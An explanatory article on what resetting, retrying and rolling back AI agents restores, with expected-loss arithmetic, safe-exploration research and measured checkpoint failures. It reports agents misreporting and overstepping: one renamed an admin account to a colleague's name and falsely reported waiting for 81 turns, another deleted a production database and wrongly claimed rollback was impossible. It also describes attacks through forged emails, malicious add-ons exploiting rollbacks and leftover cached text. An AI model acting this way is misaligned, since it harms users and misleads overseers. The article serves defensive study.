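# Retrying and Resetting AI Agents: How the Choice Affects Safety

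## What an agent's state consists of and what a reset changes

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. The program gives the model a description of the task, and the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program performs the action and gives the model the result, and the model outputs the next request. This repeats until the work ends or someone stops it. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and process paperwork, and the agents' failures range from garbling a file to sending money to the wrong account.

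The harm from such a failure depends partly on what happens afterwards. Developers can build an agent so that an operator can stop it, return it to an earlier condition and run it again, or so that its memory and effects accumulate from one task to the next. A *reset* discards some or all of what has accumulated and starts from a clean or earlier condition. A *retry* runs a failed step or task again, with or without a reset. Both are long-standing practices in computing. With agents, it is less obvious what a reset restores, because the things someone might want to restore are in several places and belong to different people.

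A language model by itself keeps nothing between calls. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, define a model as a learned function from a context c to an output y, or y = LM(c), with no separate input for earlier events. The *context* is the text that the model can see during one call. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore tells programmers that they must send the full conversation history every time. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also does this. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that Codex appends the result of each command to everything that came before and resends it all, so the total amount of data it sends grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface has an option that would avoid this, but Codex does not use it, partly to serve customers who do not let OpenAI store their data.

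An agent that seems to remember what it did ten minutes ago is working from a transcript that other software saved and gave back to it. That software is the *harness*, the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and stores its records. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions for the term: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a set of tools; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Macedo treats retry logic and memory that persists between sessions as optional. Whether an agent has a record of its earlier work, and how much of that record an operator can erase, therefore depends on how the harness was written.

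### The layers of state

An agent that handles invoices for a small company might read the ones suppliers email, check each against the company's orders, ask a manager for approval, pay through the bank's online interface and keep notes on the suppliers. Its *agent state* is everything that determines what it does next.

The deepest layer of an agent's state is the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. An ordinary run reads the weights without changing them, so a reset usually has nothing to restore. But if a developer withdraws a model, only someone with a copy of the weights can bring it back. For a closed model that is the developer, while an open-weight model can also be restored by the company that runs the agent if it has a copy. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. This makes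 it possible to bring a retired model back, but whether to do so is the company's decision. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives January 5, 2026 as the date on which Anthropic retired that model, and the customers whose agents ran on it did not choose the date.

The context lasts for a single call, but it is among the easiest layers to restore because it is mostly text and the harness can keep a log of it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service whose engineers first put the log, the harness and the agent's workspace in one container (a sealed-off environment on a server). When a container failed, the whole session was lost. The engineers then moved the log out of the container, so after a crash a fresh harness now fetches the log and resumes from the last event. However, many harnesses replace a history that grows too long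 with a shorter summary, which is called compaction, and the full text can then be recovered only from a stored original. Even a perfectly restored context can lead to a different next action, because the system samples the model's words with an element of chance.

*Persistent memory* is information that the harness saves in one session and loads into later ones. For the invoice agent, it is the supplier notes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable logs and small databases as possible formats. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses persistent memory to distinguish two kinds of agent. An agent that runs once a day and acts on what it stored last week is "always-on", while one that runs around the clock but clears everything between requests is "episodic". An operator can restore notes from a backup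 or correct them by hand if the harness keeps old versions and some record of where each note came from. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded offered any form of rollback.

Workspace files are the documents that the agent reads and changes, in this case the invoices, a spreadsheet of orders and a folder for bills it has paid. The user or the harness can restore old copies from backups or version control. Running processes are harder to restore. If the agent has started a small program that watches the mailbox, for example, the program's working data exist only while it runs, and restoring it to the same condition requires a snapshot of its memory. General-purpose tools such as DMTCP and CRIU can do this, as *AgentRewind* (2026) notes, but whoever operates the machine must have taken the snapshot beforehand. Without one, somebody has to start the program afresh.

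The outside world, including the bank, the suppliers and the manager who has already read a request for approval, is not strictly part of the agent's state, though the agent reads from it and acts on it. No harness can restore it. The bank may reverse a payment or a supplier may return the money, but either may refuse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

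The *recovery boundary* is the line between the state that a restoration puts back and the state that it leaves as it is, and the designer partly decides where it lies. A change beyond that line is an *external effect*. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve agent systems and found that the boundary enclosed the harness's own records, the project files, or an entire virtual machine with its running programs. A company's database can be inside or outside the boundary. When a user of Replit's app-building agent goes back to an earlier version, Replit restores the database only if the user asks.

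### Five operations

When the invoice agent goes wrong, its operator can intervene at any of these layers. People commonly use "restarting" to mean several of these interventions, so an example from one morning helps to distinguish them.

At 9:00 the harness saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's context, notes and files. At 9:10 the agent pays a paper supplier and moves the invoice to the "paid" folder. At 9:20 it reads a forged email saying that the cleaning firm has changed banks, and it saves the new account number in its notes. Nobody has noticed the forgery. At 9:30, with the manager's approval, the agent sends the cleaning firm's payment to the new account, but the connection drops before the bank's answer arrives.

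| Operation at 9:30 | Context | Supplier notes | Files | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No further calls; any log remains | False account number stays | As at 9:30 | Whatever went out stands |
| Retry the failed step | Stays, usually with the error message added | False number stays | As at 9:30 | The cleaning payment may go out twice |
| Restart with empty context | Only instructions, the task and any notes the harness loads | False number stays | As at 9:30 | Stand; the new run learns of them only from notes, files or the bank |
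| Roll back to 9:00 | As at 9:00 | As at 9:00, without the false number | As at 9:00, with the paper invoice back among the unpaid | Stand; the agent may make both again |
| Replace the model version | Stays, if the harness passes it on | Stay, but the new model may read them differently | As at 9:30 | Stand |

Stopping ends the calls to the model but repairs nothing. Wang and colleagues observe that it can preserve safety while blocking completion, as it does here. No more money leaves the account, but nobody can yet tell whether the cleaning firm's payment went through. A program the agent started earlier may also keep running unless the operator shuts it down too. One advantage of stopping is that it leaves the evidence in place.

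Retrying keeps everything and repeats the step. Many harnesses retry automatically because a dropped connection is usually temporary. This is harmless for an *idempotent* action, one that has the same effect whether the agent does it once or several times, such as reading an invoice. Retrying a payment can pay the bill twice, because the bank may have processed the first request even if it never replied. Wang and colleagues therefore count a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never took effect, the action is idempotent, or the receiving system filters out duplicates. Filtering is less dependable for agents than for conventional software, because an ordinary program resends the identical request, whereas the model composes a new one. If the new request has a slightly different payment reference, the bank may treat it as a second bill.

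A restart with empty context clears the transcript but leaves the rest of the agent's state. Any misreading the agent reached during the morning is gone, but the harness loads the false account number again along with the other notes, which an operator who expects a restart to clear everything may not realize. The restarted agent also finds the cleaning invoice outside the "paid" folder and no record of an attempt to pay it. Restarting only the *harness*, as Anthropic's service does after a crash, loses nothing as long as the log survives. Restarting the *task* from zero is more wasteful. AWS's *Agent memory and state management*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that a workflow without checkpoints incurs its full cost again after every interruption.

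A *rollback* restores a checkpoint, and it is the only one of the five operations that removes the false number from the notes. In the model that Wu and colleagues use, the layers inside the recovery boundary return to their state at the checkpoint, anything else inside the agent system may keep its present state, and the outside world is not rolled back. If the invoice agent is restored at 9:30 to a 9:00 checkpoint, its context, notes and files agree with one another, but all of them are wrong about the bank. A complete rollback also erases what the agent could have learned from the failed attempt. The forged email is still in the mailbox, and an agent with no record of the trouble it caused may well read it and save the same number again. *AgentRewind* tries to solve this second problem by restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping some information from earlier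 attempts as a small persistent memory.

Replacing the model version changes the weights and can leave every other layer in place. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), one installed agent moved from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness. It kept its long-term memory throughout. Such an exchange can be a less thorough reset than it appears, because the new model can pick up habits from the old one's history. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues had one model handle the first part of a series of linked tasks, such as purchases that had to fit together, and then handed the whole history to another. A small model that inherited a larger one's shopping history scored about 35 percentage points higher than it did with a history of its own. Handovers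 in the opposite direction generally made the stronger model worse. After reading the small model's transcripts, the large one mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small one had. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still present when the researchers compared only runs with identical successes and failures before the exchange, so mistakes in the inherited record cannot fully explain it. A company that replaces a careless invoice agent with a careful one but keeps the transcripts may get less careful work than it hoped for. Handing over summaries instead of raw transcripts weakened the transfer of habits, but it also removed much of the benefit when the history came from the stronger model.

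Notes can also become less useful when a different model reads them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models answer questions from each other's notes. Compared with using its own notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points for one model and fell by 13.28 for the other, while facts in a fixed, table-like format transferred almost unchanged. Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited notes, aiming for 90 percent of what the new model achieved with its own. Using the notes alone, they missed the target for all 48 test histories. When they could also use the original records, they reached it for 34 of the 48 with one of the two models. The histories were artificial and the models well below the current best, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial agent, but a new model still cannot recover information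 from notes if the old model left it out.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to estimate how often a version of the most powerful of these operations would have helped. They used a language model to assess the logs and did not rerun the agents. By this assessment, restoring the agents' own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have run into it again. In 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or third-party system, so the figures are weak evidence about failures that involve, for example, a bank. They do suggest that rollback helps a good deal with some failures and not at all with others. Rollback makes a ruined spreadsheet easy to repair, but it also makes it possible for an agent to pay the paper supplier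 twice. An assessment of each of the five operations therefore has to cover which failures it makes easier to repair and which new ones it creates.

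## How being able to recover changes the cost of a failure

To estimate the damage from an agent's errors, we have to count those that can be undone separately from those that can't. If the invoice agent garbles a spreadsheet, somebody restores yesterday's copy and loses half an hour, but if it pays a forged invoice, the money may be gone for good.

Suppose an agent carries out *N* tasks and makes an error in a fraction *p* of them. A fraction *q* of the errors are beyond repair and cost *k* each on average. The others cost *r* each, including the work of repairing them. The expected loss is then

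L = N × p × [(1 − q) × r + q × k]

A hypothetical company uses an agent to process 1,000 invoices, and the agent makes errors on 1% of them. Of those errors, 0.8% are irrecoverable. A recoverable error costs $50 in staff time, and an irrecoverable one costs $50,000.

| Kind of error | Expected number | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 9.92 | $50 | $496 |
| Irrecoverable | 0.08 | $50,000 | $4,000 |
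| All | 10 | | $4,496 |

Fewer than one error in a hundred is irrecoverable, yet these errors cause about 89% of the expected loss. Without backups, a tenth of this company's errors might be irrecoverable, and the expected loss would be $50,450. Once it has backups, restoring faster saves little. Halving the cost of a repair saves $248, while halving the share of irrecoverable errors saves about $2,000.

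The company would have trouble seeing this in its own records, because the chance of at least one irrecoverable error in a batch of 1,000 invoices is only about 7.7%. Roughly twelve batches in thirteen have none and cost about $500 each. A manager who judges the agent by one good batch will underestimate the expected loss by a factor of nine. If the company has only $40,000 in the bank, the average loss is the wrong measure, because a single irrecoverable error could close the business before the good batches made up for it.

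The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 actions that customers' agents had requested through the company's public interface. Claude classified the actions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is a share of actions rather than errors, and errors may be more or less common on irreversible actions than on others. If irreversible actions were spread evenly across all work, a task of 50 actions would have about a one in three chance of including at least one. The sample also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where repeated file edits are common. For an agent that mostly sends messages or moves money, 0.8% is probably too low.

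### Errors that come to light late

Many repairs have a deadline, and somebody has to notice the error before it passes. The blogger miclchen notes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that Gmail gives a user 30 seconds to take back a sent message, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. Its deadline therefore depends on the number of prompts since the error, so a user who sends prompts quickly has less time to notice it.

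Noticing errors in time can matter more than reducing the error rate. Suppose the invented company discovers one in twenty of its otherwise recoverable errors too late. The expected loss rises from $4,496 to about $29,300, even though the agent makes no more mistakes. Halving the error rate would now save about $14,600, while noticing every error in time would save about $24,800.

Even within the deadline, delay adds work, because the agent keeps building on the mistake and somebody has to redo that work too. Some of the damage may be permanent even when the action can be undone. As miclchen points out, colleagues may have read a chat message before the sender deletes it, and a company that withdraws a job offer loses considerable trust. Errors range from trivial to permanent, so the formula's two categories are a simplification.

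In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues that developers should treat recovery as a safety requirement alongside error prevention. Vanlightly also doubts that the agent should do the repairs, since whatever misled it into the mistake may also mislead it about the remedy. One agent that deleted a production database told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the user then performed one successfully.

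### Learning where mistakes are permanent

The difference between mistakes one can survive and mistakes one cannot can be stated precisely in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The basic method is trial and error, in which the program tries many actions, including bad ones, and shifts towards those that earned rewards. Researchers commonly divide training into bounded runs called *episodes* and return the environment to its starting condition after each one. The program keeps what it has learned, so this reset is the reverse of a complete rollback, which restores the agent but not the world.

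*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain what happens without resets. A learner has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. With resets, the learner can try both actions and stick with the better one, suffering only a single bad episode. Without resets, it chooses once, and whatever rule it follows, there is an arrangement of the two outcomes in which its chance of reaching Heaven is no better than one half. More computing power does not help, because the learner can only find out where the actions lead by trying one.

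A guarantee of good results therefore requires a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the possible assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the learner knows beforehand how to avoid the dangers, or it can get outside help. They also note that some researchers avoid the problem by how they define performance, comparing a learner only with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure a learner in Hell performs perfectly, since all actions there are equally bad.

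Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use prior knowledge to decide which plans are safe. They call an environment *ergodic* if the learner can get from any state to any other, or informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical environments are not ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again. Their learner starts with a set of probabilities about how its environment works and considers only *δ-safe* plans. A plan is δ-safe if a learner recalled at a random moment during it could get home with probability at least δ. Finding out whether such plans exist is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rules out some safe plans.

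A simulation tested this with a rover on a patch of Mars two kilometres by one, using real height data. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could not climb anything steeper than 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. With a standard exploration method, it soon got stuck in one. When the rover had to keep a 98% chance of return, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as with the standard method. When it had to keep a 70% chance, it did so about eleven times as much. With a requirement of 100%, it could not explore safely at all.

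Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden actions is not enough, because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what the learner does next and how often. The existence of a way back is also not enough if the learner cannot tell which of two routes it is. An operator who knows that one of last week's backups is sound, but not which one, has a similar problem. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers comparable guarantees with less computation. Its learner starts from a few places it knows to be safe and works outwards.

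In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns two policies, or ways of choosing actions, at the same time. The forward policy earns reward for doing the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting condition. Before taking each forward action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the agent drops the action and switches to the reset policy. As the reset policy improves, the agent can safely go further from the start.

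In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, this agent needed half as many manual resets as one that researchers reset after every episode, and it eventually earned the same reward. In another simulation, a running robot near the edge of a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as usual and ended up with a substantially higher reward, apparently because it spent less time stranded. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training.

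The main limitation, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent cannot learn to avoid a danger until it has run into that danger, or a similar one, and been rescued. The method reduces the number of rescues but still assumes that a rescue is possible, so it does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

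Penalizing irreversible actions directly has a different weakness, which miclchen credits Krakovna and colleagues with identifying in 2019. A simple penalty for making earlier states unreachable can reach its maximum after the first irreversible action. Further irreversible actions then don't increase the penalty, so the agent stops avoiding them.

An agent can also get outside help. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learns to recognize irreversible states and requests an intervention when it is in one, although it needs thousands of examples labelled as reversible or irreversible. The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) asks before it acts. In each round, it receives a description of a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding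 catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds. A learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. The learner isn't given these probabilities, because in real life people find out only whether the catastrophe happened.

The learner's *regret* is the mentor's probability of getting through all the rounds minus the learner's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they first show that in the worst case, a learner that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where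 knowing the right action in one doesn't help the learner find the right action in another. The learner never asks about most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

A fairly simple algorithm can achieve both aims if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a learner could pick up in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. It follows a standard learning method most of the time, but asks the mentor whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already endorsed the action the algorithm is about to take.

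In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to environments like Heaven or Hell, where the learner's actions determine which situations it meets later and it has to earn rewards as well as survive. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts separately, so a learner that ends up in Hell fails even if it does as well as possible there. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's without any resets, and its questions become rarer, but very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the main term of the bound on questions still allows one in about 53% of a million rounds. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build, and Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

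An agent built on a language model starts out better off than these learners because the model has learned from its training text that bank transfers are hard to reverse. The agent isn't choosing blindly between Heaven and Hell, but this knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will choose safely. The invoice agent should ask the manager about the cleaning firm's new account number, since it has never paid that account before. Whether it asks depends on whether it recognizes the change as unusual, and the forger has tried to make the change look routine.

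### Undo and the willingness to delegate

Better recovery can also increase the total loss, because people may respond by letting the agent do more unsupervised work. Suppose that before the invented company had checkpoints, each recoverable error cost it $500. The expected loss on 1,000 invoices was then $8,960, and checkpoints reduced it to $4,496. The company responds by letting the agent handle 3,000 invoices without supervision. The expected loss is now $13,488, about 50% more than before it had checkpoints, because the expected number of irrecoverable errors has tripled. The company also gets three times as much work done, which may well be worth the money.

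Interface designers have long wanted undo to make people bolder. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* argues that people click through warnings out of habit, and that a good undo function lets them close their work "with reckless abandon". UC Irvine's course notes, *UNDO*, recommend the function because it encourages people to explore a system. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to agents in 2025, when it announced checkpoints for its coding agent in *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* and told users they could "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". The checkpoints covered Claude's own file edits but not the shell commands it ran, which can also delete files. miclchen expects that people who now refuse an agent access to their email would grant it if every message waited as a draft for approval.

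People might limit the danger by taking risks only where undo works, and there is some evidence that they try. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom in low-stakes and advisory tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. When it acted without showing them a preview, they tended to regret delegating the task, even if they rated the result a success. The sample is small, and even careful people need to know which actions are irreversible. According to the UC Irvine notes, users readily understand that an action with external effects cannot be undone, but find this hard to grasp when the effects are purely local, as when they overwrite a document. A shell command that deletes files outside an agent's checkpoints is also local and irreversible.

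Measurements from Claude Code show that people supervise less closely as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The study does not isolate the effect of undo, because it did not compare users who had it with users who did not, and new users start with settings that require approval. But stepping in afterwards works only if the damage can still be repaired. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as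 which commands to run.

When people stop approving each of an agent's steps, the safety they give up depends on how well they were catching dangerous ones. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests each of them saw. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode, which looks for irreversible or destructive actions among others, blocked 89% of the same commands. At these rates, an agent under auto mode would have to issue nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one under human approval for the same number to get through. The extra work people hand over seems to be far less than that, since among business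 customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Real users look more closely at plans than at single actions. They approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

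## How checkpoints work and what they leave out

A rollback can restore only what a program has saved, as it was when it was saved. Agent systems save different things at different times, so "restore" can mean anything from reloading a conversation to recreating an entire computer.

### Three levels of saving

LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, saves the harness's own records. It treats an agent's work as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as calling the model or using a tool. It runs all the nodes that are currently due as one *superstep*, then moves on to the next ones. Wu and colleagues explain that if the developer has switched on saving, LangGraph stores a snapshot after each superstep. The snapshot contains the conversation, the intermediate results and a list of the nodes due next. The application can later resume from the latest snapshot or an earlier one.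 LangGraph then loads those records, leaves project files and running programs as they are, and runs the later nodes again with new model and tool calls. If a crash came halfway through a superstep, the restored records don't show what the agent had already done in it.

CrewAI divides work into tasks for agents with different roles. By default it saves a checkpoint when a task is complete, but a developer can also have it save after every model call. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agents' memory and each task's progress and output, and CrewAI does not repeat tasks marked complete in the checkpoint. Some systems restore checkpoints automatically. Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models, can save a checkpoint every few turns. When it retries a test that crashed, it loads the latest checkpoint, so the retry includes a rollback.

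Coding agents usually save the project's files too. Hermes and Cline both keep the copies in a hidden repository of Git, the standard version-control program, separate from the project's own history. Hermes is a general-purpose agent, and Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that its checkpoints are off by default, partly because most users never roll back. Once a user turns them on, Hermes saves before it edits a file and before commands it recognizes as destructive, such as deleting or moving files. It saves at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation. It does not count running a script as destructive, although a script can delete files.

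When the user asks for a rollback, Hermes first saves the current files so that the user can reverse the rollback. It then restores the files it changed, skips any that the user has edited since, and usually removes the last turn of the conversation. Checkpoints leave out files larger than 10 MB and folders containing more than 50,000 files, and Hermes takes no checkpoints when the agent works in a container. If a save fails, Hermes still goes ahead with the action. A user may therefore not discover that a checkpoint is missing until they need it.

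Cline, which works inside a code editor, saves a checkpoint by default after each file change or terminal command. It copies the whole project folder and links each copy to a position in the task history. The user can restore the files, the history or both. If the user restores only the files, the agent still has a record of what went wrong, but its history no longer matches the files.

E2B goes furthest by saving running programs as well as files. It provides sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where agents can run programs, and saves one only when the developer's code requests it. E2B briefly pauses the machine, copies its disk and memory, and lets it resume. To restore the copy, it starts a new machine with the same files and running programs. If the invoice agent had a small program watching the mailbox when E2B made the copy, that program would be running again with its data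 intact. The copy covers only the machine, so it doesn't include the conversation if the harness runs elsewhere and stores it there.

### Combinations that never existed

In the model that Wu and colleagues use, a rollback at time t₁ to a checkpoint saved at time t₀ produces the combination

X = (S at t₀, R, W at t₁)

S is the state inside the recovery boundary, R is the rest of the agent system, and W is the outside world. A program in R that kept running has newer state than the checkpoint, while one that crashed and restarted from scratch may have older state. Even if each part of X is correct on its own, the parts may never have existed at the same time.

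Suppose a coding agent has to remove malware from a project before its release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the files and records that they passed. A later step fails, and the user restores the files from before the clean-up. This brings back the malware, but the agent still has its record of the successful scan, so it releases the project as verified. The scan and the restore both worked as designed. Wu and colleagues produced this outcome in Hermes, where a rollback can take the files back many turns but the conversation only one.

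Their term for what is missing is *execution continuity*. The facts and permissions that an agent carries across a rollback must fit a history that could have happened without one. The malware example fails because no such history leads to the restored combination. In other cases the combination is possible but the next step is not, as when an agent returns to the moment before a payment and uses a one-time approval again. Wu and colleagues define five classes of failure:

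- *Incomplete internal state coverage* means that the checkpoint omits part of the agent system that the resumed work depends on. In the malware example, the checkpoint covers the files but not the record of the scan. The omitted part can also be too old, as when a crashed workspace restarts from its original template while the harness's records still describe a later file as validated.
- *Inconsistent checkpoint state* means that the checkpoint covers the necessary parts but they come from different moments, so one reflects an event that has not yet happened in another. Cline can produce this when a user restores the files without the history.
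- *External state mismatch* means that the restored state relies on something about the outside world that is no longer true. An agent might restore an old list of employees and send confidential documents to somebody who has left the company.
- *Unbound nondeterministic replay* means that the agent repeats a step from the same starting point and gets a different result, with nothing to stop it from relying on decisions that concerned the first result. An approval for one plan could then cover another, or a check that failed could pass on a later attempt.
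- *Unrecorded external effects* are changes to the outside world that the agent no longer knows about after a rollback. For example, an agent obtains a new access key from a cloud provider, crashes before noting it down, and requests another after the rollback. The first key still works, and nobody is keeping track of it.

### How common these failures are

To measure this, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for 1,735 runs in total. Of these tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs such as configuring systems and writing software. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved command lines, databases and a simulated household. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4. Analysis agents recorded each run, looked for possible failures, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and checked which failures occurred. The researchers also labelled every case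 by hand. Judged against those labels, 98.7% of the failures that the analysis reported were real, and it missed almost none.

The table gives the share of runs in which each failure occurred.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
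| External state mismatch | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effects | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

E2B avoids the first two failures inside the sandbox because it copies the machine's disk and memory at the same instant. LangGraph and CrewAI also avoid inconsistency, because each saves its own records together, but they omit the files that most of these tasks depend on. Hermes and Cline save files, which they must then match to a conversation that can change separately. All of the inconsistent checkpoints came from these two systems, so the overall figure of 28.2% does not describe any of the five systems well. Adding files to a checkpoint made incomplete coverage somewhat less common but introduced inconsistency, which the simpler systems did not have.

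Even E2B cannot prevent external mismatches, some of which depend on wording. Across all the runs, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, most often "now" and "current state". If the invoice agent restores a plan to pay "the bills due now", the plan may cover different bills than it did when the harness saved it. A plan that lists invoice numbers and dates avoids this problem. The zero for CrewAI is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything outside, but elsewhere they say it saves when a task is complete.

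Replays often produce different results because the model's output varies from run to run and tools may return different answers. A vague plan makes this worse, since small differences in wording can lead the agent to choose a different next step. Wu and colleagues recommend saving explicit procedures and success conditions so that the restored agent has fewer choices to make.

Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because most tasks used local files, databases or simulations, and few sent an outside service anything that would remain after a rollback. The 2.3% figure is weak evidence about agents that handle payments or messages. In workflows that Wu and colleagues built around such actions, recovery from a badly timed crash failed more than 90% of the time.

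These percentages don't measure the chance of a successful attack. The researchers forced a rollback in every run, but in ordinary use a rollback happens only when somebody needs one. They also counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could alter the outcome of the task, so many of the failures would spoil the work without helping an attacker. An attacker would usually need some influence over the agent's instructions or tools as well as a way to cause a rollback. Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker had this influence through a malicious add-on the agent was following, and they turned all 30 of the failures they sampled into working attacks. How often such failures cause harm in practice is still unknown.

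### State left on the model's server

A rollback can also miss state held on the server that runs the model. As the model reads text, the server calculates numbers called keys and values for each word or part of a word, and the model uses them to produce later words. The server stores them in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Some applications send only the newest text and have the server continue from the cache. If such an application removes text from the conversation but keeps the old cache, the model still responds as though the removed text were there. An operator could therefore delete the forged email from the invoice agent's conversation, and the agent might still pay the forger.

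*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that leftover cache changed 25 of 63 decisions, a result cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved finance desk. Before the agent decided, the application showed it text that named a different recipient, then rejected that part of the work and deleted it from the conversation. Zhang and Yang compared decisions made with the old cache to decisions made with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation. The application sent exactly the same final text in both cases.

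The experiment covered all 63 combinations of seven open-weight models, three sources for the deleted text and three strengths of wording. The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of them with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Deleted text that only mentioned a recipient, without giving an order, still changed 7 of 21 decisions. Replacing only the name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length eliminated all 25 errors, so the length of the cache was not the cause.

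Two models failed in all nine of their combinations, two failed in some, and three never failed, so the overall failure rate of 40% depends on which models the researchers chose. The old cache was present in all seven, and Zhang and Yang warn that a model that ignored it here might not ignore it with a different prompt.

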